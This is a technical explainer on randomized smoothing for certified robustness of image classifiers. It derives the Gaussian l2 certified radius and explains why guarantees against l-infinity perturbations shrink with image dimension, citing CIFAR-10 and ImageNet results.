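# Randomized smoothing beyond l2 perturbations: why the guarantees shrink as dimension grows

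## What is randomized smoothing, and what does it guarantee?

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier provably resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. When one class wins by a clear margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result. The method works with any classifier, including very large neural networks, though most work on it concerns images. The standard version uses Gaussian noise and measures the size of a change by Euclidean length.

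### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Image classifiers that do well on ordinary test pictures often fail on pictures that somebody has altered on purpose, called adversarial examples, even when the alteration is too slight for a person to notice. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, describe a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake it for a yield sign. These alterations are not hard to find. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, attackers typically use the same kind of gradient descent that trains the network.

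A guarantee against such attacks has to state which alterations it covers. To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, and the length of the list is its dimension, d. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. An image from ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, has 150,528 at the usual size. An alteration is a second list of d numbers, δ, which the attacker adds to the first. The usual yardstick for its size is the l_p norm:

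‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 the formula adds up the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it gives Euclidean length. As p grows without limit the result approaches the largest single change, which is the l-infinity norm. Researchers also speak of an l0 norm, strictly speaking not a norm at all, which counts the altered entries. Here are two changes to an image of only four values:

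| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two changes have the same Euclidean length, but the evenly spread one is larger in the l1 norm and smaller in the l-infinity norm.

The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make, which here is always all changes up to a given size in a given norm. A small l0 budget describes the sticker, because it lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount. A small l-infinity budget allows a slight change to every pixel, rather like a shift in the lighting. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) call l-infinity the most standard threat model, usually with a limit of 8 or 16 intensity levels out of 255 per pixel. Rotating a picture or sliding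 it sideways generally exceeds all of these budgets.

### Defences that survive attacks and defences with a proof

Most defences are empirical. The most successful of them, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. If an attack on the trained network fails, the defender learns little more than that this particular attack failed. Cullen and colleagues describe the cycle that followed. Adversarial training countered attacks that took a single gradient step, so attackers moved to several steps. Defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then broke it too.

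A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within the threat model alters the prediction. Exact certification methods determine whether a harmful change exists, while conservative methods either prove that none exists or give no answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods had not scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods that track a network layer by layer had scaled further, but not to ImageNet, and they needed particular architectures or heavy adaptation.

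Randomized smoothing builds a second classifier on top of a network without needing to know the network's internals. The guarantee applies to this second classifier, not to the network itself.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The ordinary model is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to give when noise ε disturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

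In the standard version, ε is Gaussian. Each of the d values receives an independent draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma), the noise level. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. If an attacker shifts x a little, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still overlaps almost entirely with the original, so the probability of each class cannot change much.

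How far it can move determines the guarantee. Write p_A for the top-class probability, the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class under noise, and p_B for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its answer for every change of Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.977 about 2. Since the runner-up can have at most what the winner leaves over, p_B is no larger than 1 − p_A, and putting that in gives the form in common use:

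R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

R is the certified radius. It is positive only if p_A exceeds one half, and it grows with both the noise level and p_A.

The theorem assumes nothing about f. A certificate that uses only the class probabilities under the smoothing noise, and therefore holds for every base classifier with those probabilities, is called a black-box certificate. This generality is the method's main attraction, because it covers future architectures and models that can be reached only through a company's interface. But the radius must hold for even the least robust classifier with those probabilities, so it is only a lower bound on the true robustness and may be far below it. For example, Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version predicts the same class for every input, so no perturbation can change its prediction, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily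 close to zero.

### How certification runs in practice

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so certification relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues set out the procedure that is still typical:

1. Draw a few noisy copies of the input, 100 in their experiments, run the base classifier on them and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw many fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count how often the candidate comes up. Reusing the batch that picked the candidate would flatter it.
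3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution: it finds the value of p_A at which a count this high would be just improbable enough to reject.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and return the class with its radius. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and the classifier returns the candidate class on 90,000 of 100,000 noisy draws. With an allowed error of 0.1%, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 0.897 and the certified radius is about 0.63. With the same 90% share from 1,000 draws, the certificate is still valid, but the bound falls to about 0.867 and the radius to about 0.56.

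The guarantee therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of error per input at this setting, due entirely to sampling. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would increase the radius only to about 4.3σ.

To compare whole classifiers, researchers report certified accuracy: the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a stated size. At radius zero this is simply its ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues obtained these figures on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

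| Noise level σ | l2 radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise the image through the noise. The zeros at the two lowest noise levels result from the sampling ceiling. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. A change of Euclidean length 1 could alter one pixel value by the full 255 levels, a hundred by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

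Those results depend on training the base classifier with noise. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones, which makes its p_A much lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on images with Gaussian noise of the same level as that used for smoothing. This remains normal practice, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply without it on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

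A certified radius guarantees that the classifier's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a constant probability of 0.75. Every input receives a certificate, even though nearly all the answers may be wrong. An adversarial example can also receive a certificate, so having one doesn't show that an input hasn't already been tampered with. Certified accuracy accounts for correctness by counting only correct answers, but this requires the true labels, which are available for a test set but not in a deployed system.

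### Where the method came from and where it stands

The first guarantee came from differential privacy, a standard for database queries in which random noise limits how much changing one record can shift the probability of any output. Lecuyer and colleagues applied this idea to images, with pixels in place of records. The noise limits how much a small change to the image can move each class's average score, so a class with a large enough lead remains the highest-scoring one. Their system, PixelDP, added Gaussian or Laplace noise to the input or after an early layer of the network, and it was the first certified defence to work at the scale of ImageNet.

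In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) obtained larger radii using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. An attack can change the winning class only if the distributions of answers before and after it differ by some minimum divergence, and a short enough shift of Gaussian noise cannot produce that much. Both guarantees were loose, meaning the smoothed classifier was always more robust than they indicated. Cohen and colleagues closed the gap in 2019. Their radius R is tight, meaning that for any longer change to the input, some base classifier with the same class probabilities would let the attack succeed.

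The formula has not changed since, and much recent work addresses how long sampling takes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. At that speed, a full ImageNet evaluation of 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026). *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the class probabilities in one pass. It came within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy of ordinary sampling with 10,000 passes, but the main comparison allowed both methods a failure rate of 25%, far above 0.1%.

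Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, similarly accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation. On ImageNet, at the small l2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 56% with 2,000 passes through the model per image. Their method reached 49% with 51 passes, 50 of which were used to choose the label. Its guarantee limits wrongly approved predictions to an average of 5% over many inputs, rather than holding for each input. Both accuracies were higher than the 41% reached by the best certificate without smoothing in their comparison, which used a different architecture.

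More efficient sampling makes the same radius easier to obtain but doesn't change the norm in which it holds. For Gaussian noise, that norm is l2. Cohen and colleagues showed that, given only the class probabilities, the perturbations guaranteed not to change the prediction form exactly an l2 ball. They suspected that other noise distributions might yield "similarly natural robustness guarantees" for other sets of perturbations, including general l_p balls. Blum and colleagues took this up as an open problem. Others had already confirmed special cases for p below 2, and Blum and colleagues gave a hardness result for p above 2, which includes l-infinity.

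## Why does Gaussian noise suit Euclidean (l2) perturbations?

For Gaussian noise, the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) limits only the Euclidean length of a change, and its formula does not contain the dimension d. Both properties follow from the proof, which reduces a problem about every possible classifier of thousands of pixel values to one about a single normally distributed number.

### The least robust classifier

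Suppose an attack changes an input x to x + δ, and for now treat all classes other than the winner, A, as a single class B. The base classifier f returns A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A. The smoothed classifier still returns A after the attack if f returns A more than half the time on noisy copies of x + δ. Nobody knows in which regions of the input space a large network returns A, so the proof relies only on p_A. It considers, among all classifiers with that p_A, the one that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ. If even that classifier returns A more than half the time, f must too.

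*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats this search as a fractional knapsack problem, in which somebody fills a bag with divisible goods of different value and weight. Imagine the input space cut into tiny cells. Labelling a cell A adds the probability that the original noise lands there to one total, which must come to p_A. It also adds the probability that the shifted noise lands there to a second total, which should end up as small as possible. The solution is to rank the cells by the ratio

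density of the shifted noise / density of the original noise

and to label them A from the lowest ratio upwards until the first total reaches p_A. The least robust classifier therefore returns A where noisy copies of the clean input are common and noisy copies of the altered input are rare, as *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains.

No other labelling with the same p_A gives A a smaller probability under the shifted noise. Any such labelling must replace some cells below the cut-off with cells above it that have the same total probability under the original noise. The new cells all have higher ratios than the ones they replace, so the exchange can only increase the probability of A under the shifted noise.

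This result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. It concerns how to decide which of two distributions produced a single draw. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test sets a threshold on the same ratio. The least robust classifier is therefore the best test for telling the original noise from the shifted noise.

The lemma works for any noise that has a density. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) applies it to many distributions and explains that, for most of them, the shape of the region below the cut-off is hard to handle. For Gaussian noise, the shape is as simple as possible.

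### From a half-space to the radius

The Gaussian density at a point z is proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖₂² / 2σ²). The shifted density has the same form with x + δ in place of x. When one divides the second by the first, the terms in ‖z − x‖₂² cancel and leave

ratio = exp( δ·(z − x) / σ² − ‖δ‖₂² / 2σ² )

The dot product δ·(z − x) is the length of δ times the distance from x to z in the direction of the attack. The ratio is therefore constant on every plane perpendicular to δ and increases along δ. The cells below the cut-off fill the half-space on one side of such a plane. Cohen and colleagues showed that the least robust classifier is linear. It returns A up to a plane perpendicular to the attack and B beyond it.

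Only the position along the direction of δ now matters. Call it t, measured from x. Under the original noise, t follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so class A has probability p_A if the boundary lies at t = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The attack moves the mean of t to ‖δ‖₂ and leaves its standard deviation alone. The probability of A becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

The worst-case probability of the top class at x + δ exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). This certified radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary of the least robust classifier consistent with p_A.

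With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, that boundary lies 0.64 from the input, and the lowest possible probability of class A falls as follows:

| Euclidean length of the change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible probability of A | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

When the formula includes a separate runner-up probability p_B, the worst case has two parallel planes. Class A fills the half-space behind the first plane, class B fills the half-space beyond the second, and the remaining classes lie between them. The attack lowers the probability of A as before and raises that of B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The two probabilities become equal when ‖δ‖₂ = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which explains the factor of one half.

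Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius by bounding how fast a class probability can change as the input moves. They proved that Φ⁻¹ of the probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of Euclidean distance in any direction, with the half-space again the extreme case. A high p_A is valuable because it can fall only slowly at first. At σ = 1, a probability of 0.5 can fall at a rate of 0.40 per unit of distance, but a probability of 0.99 can at first fall at only 0.027 per unit, about fifteen times more slowly.

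Both proofs require p_A to be the probability of a fixed event under the complete Gaussian noise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows the problem with discarding some noisy copies before counting the votes. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one class wins 90% of the rest, it reports a probability of 0.9, although the probability that a copy survives and receives that class may be only 0.09.

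Their simplest counterexample has one dimension and σ = 1. The system assigns noisy copies below −1 to one class and copies above 1 to another, and discards the rest. At the input −0.1, the first class wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the predicted class changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The two classes' probabilities over all copies, before filtering, are 0.184 and 0.136, and the two-class formula uses them to give a radius of exactly 0.1. Filtering is harmless if the region the system keeps is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

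### Why the radius cannot be larger

The half-space example also shows that the radius R is tight. For any change δ longer than R, the linear classifier built above has the required p_A, but the smoothed answer changes at x + δ. No proof that uses only p_A can rule out this classifier, so none can certify a larger radius.

However, the least robust classifier differs for each direction of attack, and a real network is only one classifier. The certificate can therefore underestimate the network's robustness, by an amount that depends on the shape of its decision regions. In one extreme case that Cohen and colleagues worked out, f is a linear classifier with two classes. Smoothing then leaves all its answers unchanged, and the formula gives the exact distance from the input to the boundary at any noise level.

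The other extreme is their classifier whose smoothed version never changes its answer. The base classifier returns B on a slab extending 0.613 to either side of the input, and A everywhere else. With σ = 1, B has probability 0.46 at the centre of the slab and less away from it, so the smoothed classifier always returns A. The certified radius at the centre is still only 0.1, because a classifier with a flat boundary at that distance would also give p_A = 0.54.

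Some evidence suggests that trained networks are closer to the flat boundary than to the slab. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested networks without smoothing. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For a flat boundary, that distance is σ · Φ⁻¹(0.99), the same expression as the certified radius. Most test images roughly fit this formula for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

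The match was loose for individual images. In one ImageNet example with σ = 0.08, the network assigned 0.1% of noisy copies to a particular wrong class. If the boundary with that class were flat, it would lie at a distance of 0.246 from the image. An attack aimed at that class succeeded at a distance of 0.189, and an attack free to choose any class succeeded at 0.024. These are errors of the base network, so they do not contradict the guarantee for the smoothed classifier.

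Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem. It shows that, among all error regions with the same probability under noise, a half-space puts the typical noisy copy furthest from its nearest error. The half-space is the best case for that distance but the worst case for the smoothed classifier, whose guarantee depends on how much the probability of error can grow when the noise shifts. Scattered errors lie closer to most noisy copies, but a shift in the noise gains some of them and loses others, whereas a shift towards errors gathered on one side gains errors without losing any.

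### The ceiling set by sampling

The formula allows an unlimited radius as p_A approaches 1, but a finite sample can never establish that p_A equals 1. In the most favourable case, f returns the same class on all n noisy copies. A classifier with top-class probability p_A does this with probability p_A^n, and setting that equal to the allowed error α gives the Clopper-Pearson bound:

lower bound = α^(1/n), and therefore R can be at most σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

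With α = 0.001, the ceiling depends on the number of copies as follows:

| Noisy copies, all given the same class | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ | 2.2 |

Taking ten times as many samples divides the remaining uncertainty about p_A by ten. But the tail of the normal distribution falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), so the radius increases only a little, growing no faster than the square root of the logarithm of n. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 copies, and a radius of 5σ about 24 million. Raising the accepted risk of error, α, from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the maximum radius for 100,000 copies only from 3.81σ to 3.91σ.

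Cohen and colleagues encountered the limit on the certified radius on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. The limit comes from counting votes and does not depend on the input's dimension.

### Noise in thousands of dimensions

Gaussian noise gets longer as the dimension d grows. Its squared length is the sum of d independent squares, each with an average of σ², so its typical length is σ√d. Chance variations between the coordinates largely cancel out, so the standard deviation of the length is only about σ/√2, however large d is. In many dimensions, the noise therefore lies in a thin shell far from its centre, but its component along any fixed direction is still a normal variable with standard deviation σ.

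With σ = 0.5, and a base classifier that reaches p_A = 0.99 on both datasets, the numbers are:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Typical length of the noise | 27.7 | 194 |
| Standard deviation of that length | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation along any fixed direction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Certified radius | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The noisy copies of an image almost never land inside the certified ball. On CIFAR-10 they lie about 24 times as far from the image as the ball's edge, and on ImageNet about 167 times. The guarantee therefore does not come from sampling points within the ball and finding them safe. Because the noisy copies are so far from the clean image, the base classifier also needs training on noisy images.

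The distant copies carry information about nearby points because the proof depends on the share of them that lies beyond a plane. Ford and colleagues compare this to slicing a sphere. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must pass close to the centre.

They give the example of a linear classifier with a 1% error rate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. Its nearest error is 0.23 away in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the noise typically has a length of 0.17, which is less than that distance. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, its typical length is 5.54, more than twenty times the distance.

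An attack also barely moves the shell. A change of length 1.16 is almost perpendicular to nearly every noise vector, so on CIFAR-10 it increases the typical distance of the noisy copies from the original image only from 27.71 to 27.74. The shift is noticeable only along the direction of the attack, where 1.16 is more than twice the noise's standard deviation of 0.5.

The total variation distance measures this overlap. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (2018) notes that no general closed formula is known, but the case of two Gaussians that differ only in their centres is easy. The event that separates them best is the half-space bounded by the plane midway between the centres. For centres a distance R apart, this half-space has probability Φ(R/2σ) under one distribution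 and 1 − Φ(R/2σ) under the other, so the total variation distance is

2 · Φ(R / 2σ) − 1

The formula again does not depend on the dimension d, so the distances are the same for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.08, and a shift of 1.16 gives about 0.76.

The total variation distance alone is enough for a certificate, since no class probability can fall by more than that distance. With p_A = 0.99, the prediction cannot change while the distance is below 0.49, which gives a radius of 0.66 at σ = 0.5. The Neyman-Pearson argument gives a radius of 1.16 because it uses only events that have probability 0.99 before the perturbation, and the event that best separates the two distributions has a lower probability than that. When p_A is only slightly above one half, the two methods give nearly the same radius.

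Total variation is still useful for comparing noises because it does not depend on the classifier. Blum and colleagues restate the Gaussian guarantee in a similar way. If the probabilities of the top two classes differ by more than some gap, a noise level of 2r divided by that gap is enough to protect the answer against every change of Euclidean length r. This holds for every base classifier and in any number of dimensions.

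### The same protection in every direction

The Gaussian density depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged. Whichever direction the attacker chooses, the noise along it has standard deviation σ, and the least robust classifier for that direction has its boundary at the same distance. The certificate therefore covers a Euclidean ball of perturbations.

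Blum and colleagues attribute most of the successes against l2 attacks to the Gaussian's spherical symmetry. Other noise distributions share this symmetry if their level sets (sets of points with equal density) are spheres. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, several such distributions performed about as well as the Gaussian against l2 attacks but did not beat it.

If the noise lacks this symmetry, the certified region has a different shape. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) studies Gaussian noise whose level varies by direction and obtains an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions) that extends σ_i · Φ⁻¹(p_A) along each axis i, where σ_i is the noise level along that axis. If the noise level is 0.25 along one axis and 0.5 along another, then at p_A = 0.99 the ellipse extends 0.58 along the first and 1.16 along the second. An l2 guarantee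 has to hold in every direction, so its radius is only 0.58.

The opposite mismatch arises when the threat model uses a norm that treats directions differently, because the certificate is round and the threat model is not. The two changes to a four-value image compared earlier, one concentrated and one evenly spread, have different l-infinity sizes but the same Euclidean length, so a certificate from Gaussian noise covers either both or neither.

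The set of all changes with l1 norm up to r is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, at Euclidean distance r from the centre. The diamond fits inside a ball of radius r, so a Gaussian l2 certificate of radius r covers all of these changes, as well as some outside the diamond. For l-infinity the set is a cube. The centre of each face lies at distance r, but each corner, where all d pixel values change by r, lies at distance r√d, which is 55r on CIFAR-10 and 388r on ImageNet. For every p above 2, the furthest changes also lie beyond r. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) divides the l2 radius by d^(1/2 − 1/p) to get the l_p radius that Gaussian noise can certify.

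## How much protection is left when every pixel may change a little (l-infinity)?

A Gaussian certificate with Euclidean radius R also covers every change in which no value moves by more than R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. On small images, smoothing can compete with other certified defences when each value may change by up to 2 intensity levels out of 255. At 8 levels, other methods certify more CIFAR-10 images, and on full-size ImageNet images the change that smoothing can certify is far smaller than 8 levels.

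### Converting the radius

Converting an l2 guarantee to another l_p norm depends on the largest Euclidean distance an attacker can move the input within the l_p budget. An l-infinity budget of r lets the attacker change each of the d pixel values by up to r, which can move the input as far as r√d. An l2 guarantee of radius R therefore covers all these changes only if r is at most R/√d.

For any other p above 2, the longest change follows from an inequality between averages. The root mean square of a list of numbers never exceeds the p-th root of their mean p-th power:

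(‖δ‖₂² / d)^(1/2) ≤ (‖δ‖_p^p / d)^(1/p)

Multiplying both sides by √d gives ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) · ‖δ‖_p, with equality when all entries have the same absolute value. The largest l_p ball inside an l2 ball of radius R therefore has radius

r = R · d^(1/p − 1/2)

The l2 radius shrinks by these factors:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 1 | 1 |
| l3 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| l4 | 7.4 | 19.7 |
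| l8 | 20 | 87 |
| l-infinity | 55 | 388 |

Excluding the cube's extreme corners would recover little of the loss. A random point in a cube whose faces lie at distance r from its centre is typically r√(d/3) from the centre, which is 32r on CIFAR-10 and 224r on ImageNet. A certificate that covered only such typical points would have a radius just 1.7 times larger.

Cullen and colleagues state the conversion for an attacker who works in the l_q norm against a defender with an l_p certificate of radius r_p. If q is below p, the certificate keeps its full radius. If q is above p, adversarial examples may exist at any size above d^(1/q − 1/p) · r_p.

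Blum and colleagues conclude from a lower bound, discussed in later sections, that Gaussian smoothing with the certified l2 radius divided by √d is almost the best smoothing can do for the cube, even with other noise distributions.

### Why noise does not hide a change in brightness

Cohen and colleagues offer the intuition that large random perturbations "drown out" small adversarial ones. In an l-infinity attack, the noise drowns out the change to each pixel but not the combined change across the whole image.

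Suppose an attacker brightens an ImageNet picture by adding 8/255, or about 0.031, to all 150,528 values. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise in each value is about 16 times the shift. Someone who saw only one noisy value could guess whether the attacker had brightened the picture barely better than chance.

Averaging many values makes the shift visible because the noise largely cancels out and the shift, which is the same everywhere, remains. The mean of d independent noise values has a standard deviation of σ/√d, which here is 0.5/388, or 0.0013. The brightening moves the mean by 0.031, about 24 of these standard deviations.

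| Noisy values averaged | Standard deviation of the mean | Shift in standard deviations | Best possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 62% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.009 | 3.5 | 96% |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 0.0013 | 24 | practically 100% |

Suppose a base classifier averages all the values of its noisy input and returns class A if the mean is less than 4/255 above the mean of the clean picture, and class B otherwise. On noisy copies of the clean picture, the mean lies about 12 standard deviations below the threshold, so p_A is practically 1. On noisy copies of the brightened picture, it lies about 12 standard deviations above the threshold, so the probability of class B is practically 1. The smoothed answer therefore changes from A to B, even though all 100,000 noisy copies of the clean picture would have received class A.

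This classifier is the half-space from the Neyman-Pearson argument, with its boundary perpendicular to the direction in which all values rise equally. The brightness shift has Euclidean length 12.2, and dividing by σ gives the same 24.

A black-box certificate uses only p_A, so it cannot rule out a network that changes its label when a picture becomes 3% brighter, even though a sensible network would not. Brightening is also only one of 2^d patterns available to the attacker, each of which raises or lowers every value by 8/255. For each pattern, some classifier can detect the change just as easily by flipping the signs of the lowered values before averaging.

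### The l2 radius that each budget requires

The conversion also gives the l2 radius a certificate needs to cover a given l-infinity budget. That radius sets a minimum noise level σ, because 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ.

| Images and l-infinity budget | l2 radius needed | Smallest σ, if all 100,000 copies agree | σ needed if p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
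| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 3.04 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at σ = 3.2 the standard deviation of the noise is more than three times the difference between black and white. Experiments have used much less noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests ImageNet at noise levels of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Even at 2.0, a certificate from 100,000 copies could cover at most 5 intensity levels per value.

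### What smoothing achieves on CIFAR-10

Blum and colleagues measured certified accuracy at 2/255. They trained a ResNet-110, a standard image network, on pictures with Gaussian noise of level 0.12, and added a penalty from TRADES, an adversarial training method. A ten-step attack searches for the most harmful change of Euclidean length 0.435 to each noisy picture, and the penalty grows with the difference this change makes to the network's output. They then certified an l2 radius in the usual way and divided it by √d.

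This gave a certified accuracy of 62.6% and an ordinary accuracy of 78.8%. The noise level was barely above the minimum in the table, so certification required nearly all the noisy copies to receive the same class. With the usual 100,000 copies and 0.1% allowed error, at most three could receive a different one. Blum and colleagues still considered the certified accuracy too low for security-critical uses, which they said need 70% or more.

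The comparison also included deterministic methods, which bound a network's output by calculation instead of sampling. The best of these reached 54.0%, and Wong and colleagues' 2018 method reached 53.9%. So in 2020, a certificate built for a ball outperformed certificates built for the cube, at least at this small radius.

Another smoothed classifier in the comparison reached 60.8% using SmoothAdv, the training method from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. During training, SmoothAdv searches an l2 ball for the change that most reduces the correct class's probability, averaged over several noisy copies. It then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered picture. The certificate formula stays the same, and the gain comes entirely from a higher p_A.

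SmoothAdv also gives the clearest measurement near an l-infinity radius of 8/255, which requires an l2 radius of 1.74. At an l2 radius of 1.75, its certified accuracy was 24%, or 25% with additional training data, compared with 10% for Cohen and colleagues.

Later work obtained a higher p_A by removing the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) placed a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models learn to generate images by reconstructing pictures from versions with added Gaussian noise. For a given σ, the method selects the training stage with the same amount of noise relative to the picture, runs the diffusion model once and passes the cleaned picture to the classifier. The smoothing theorem applies to the pair without modification because it allows any base classifier.

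Carlini and colleagues report l2 results, which can be converted to l-infinity results. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary accuracy of 91.2%, certified accuracy was 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at radius 0.5. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3 intensity levels per value, so certified accuracy at 2/255 is at least 65.5%, and linear interpolation between the two measurements gives about 69%. The best certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 35.5%, and it must be lower still at 8/255 because certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows.

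Later work still focuses on l2. For example, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves l2 certificates by training the classifier to handle the difference between denoised images and real ones.

### Methods that start from the cube

The factor √d comes from fitting a cube into a ball, and a method that works with the cube itself avoids it. The simplest is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − r to x + r and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each later value can take. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate it with a tiny network:

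output = 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1

The sum lies between −2 and 2, so its positive part lies between 0 and 2, and so does the output. In a classifier, the relevant output is the correct class's lead over each other class. If the lower bound on every lead is above zero, no change within the cube can alter the prediction.

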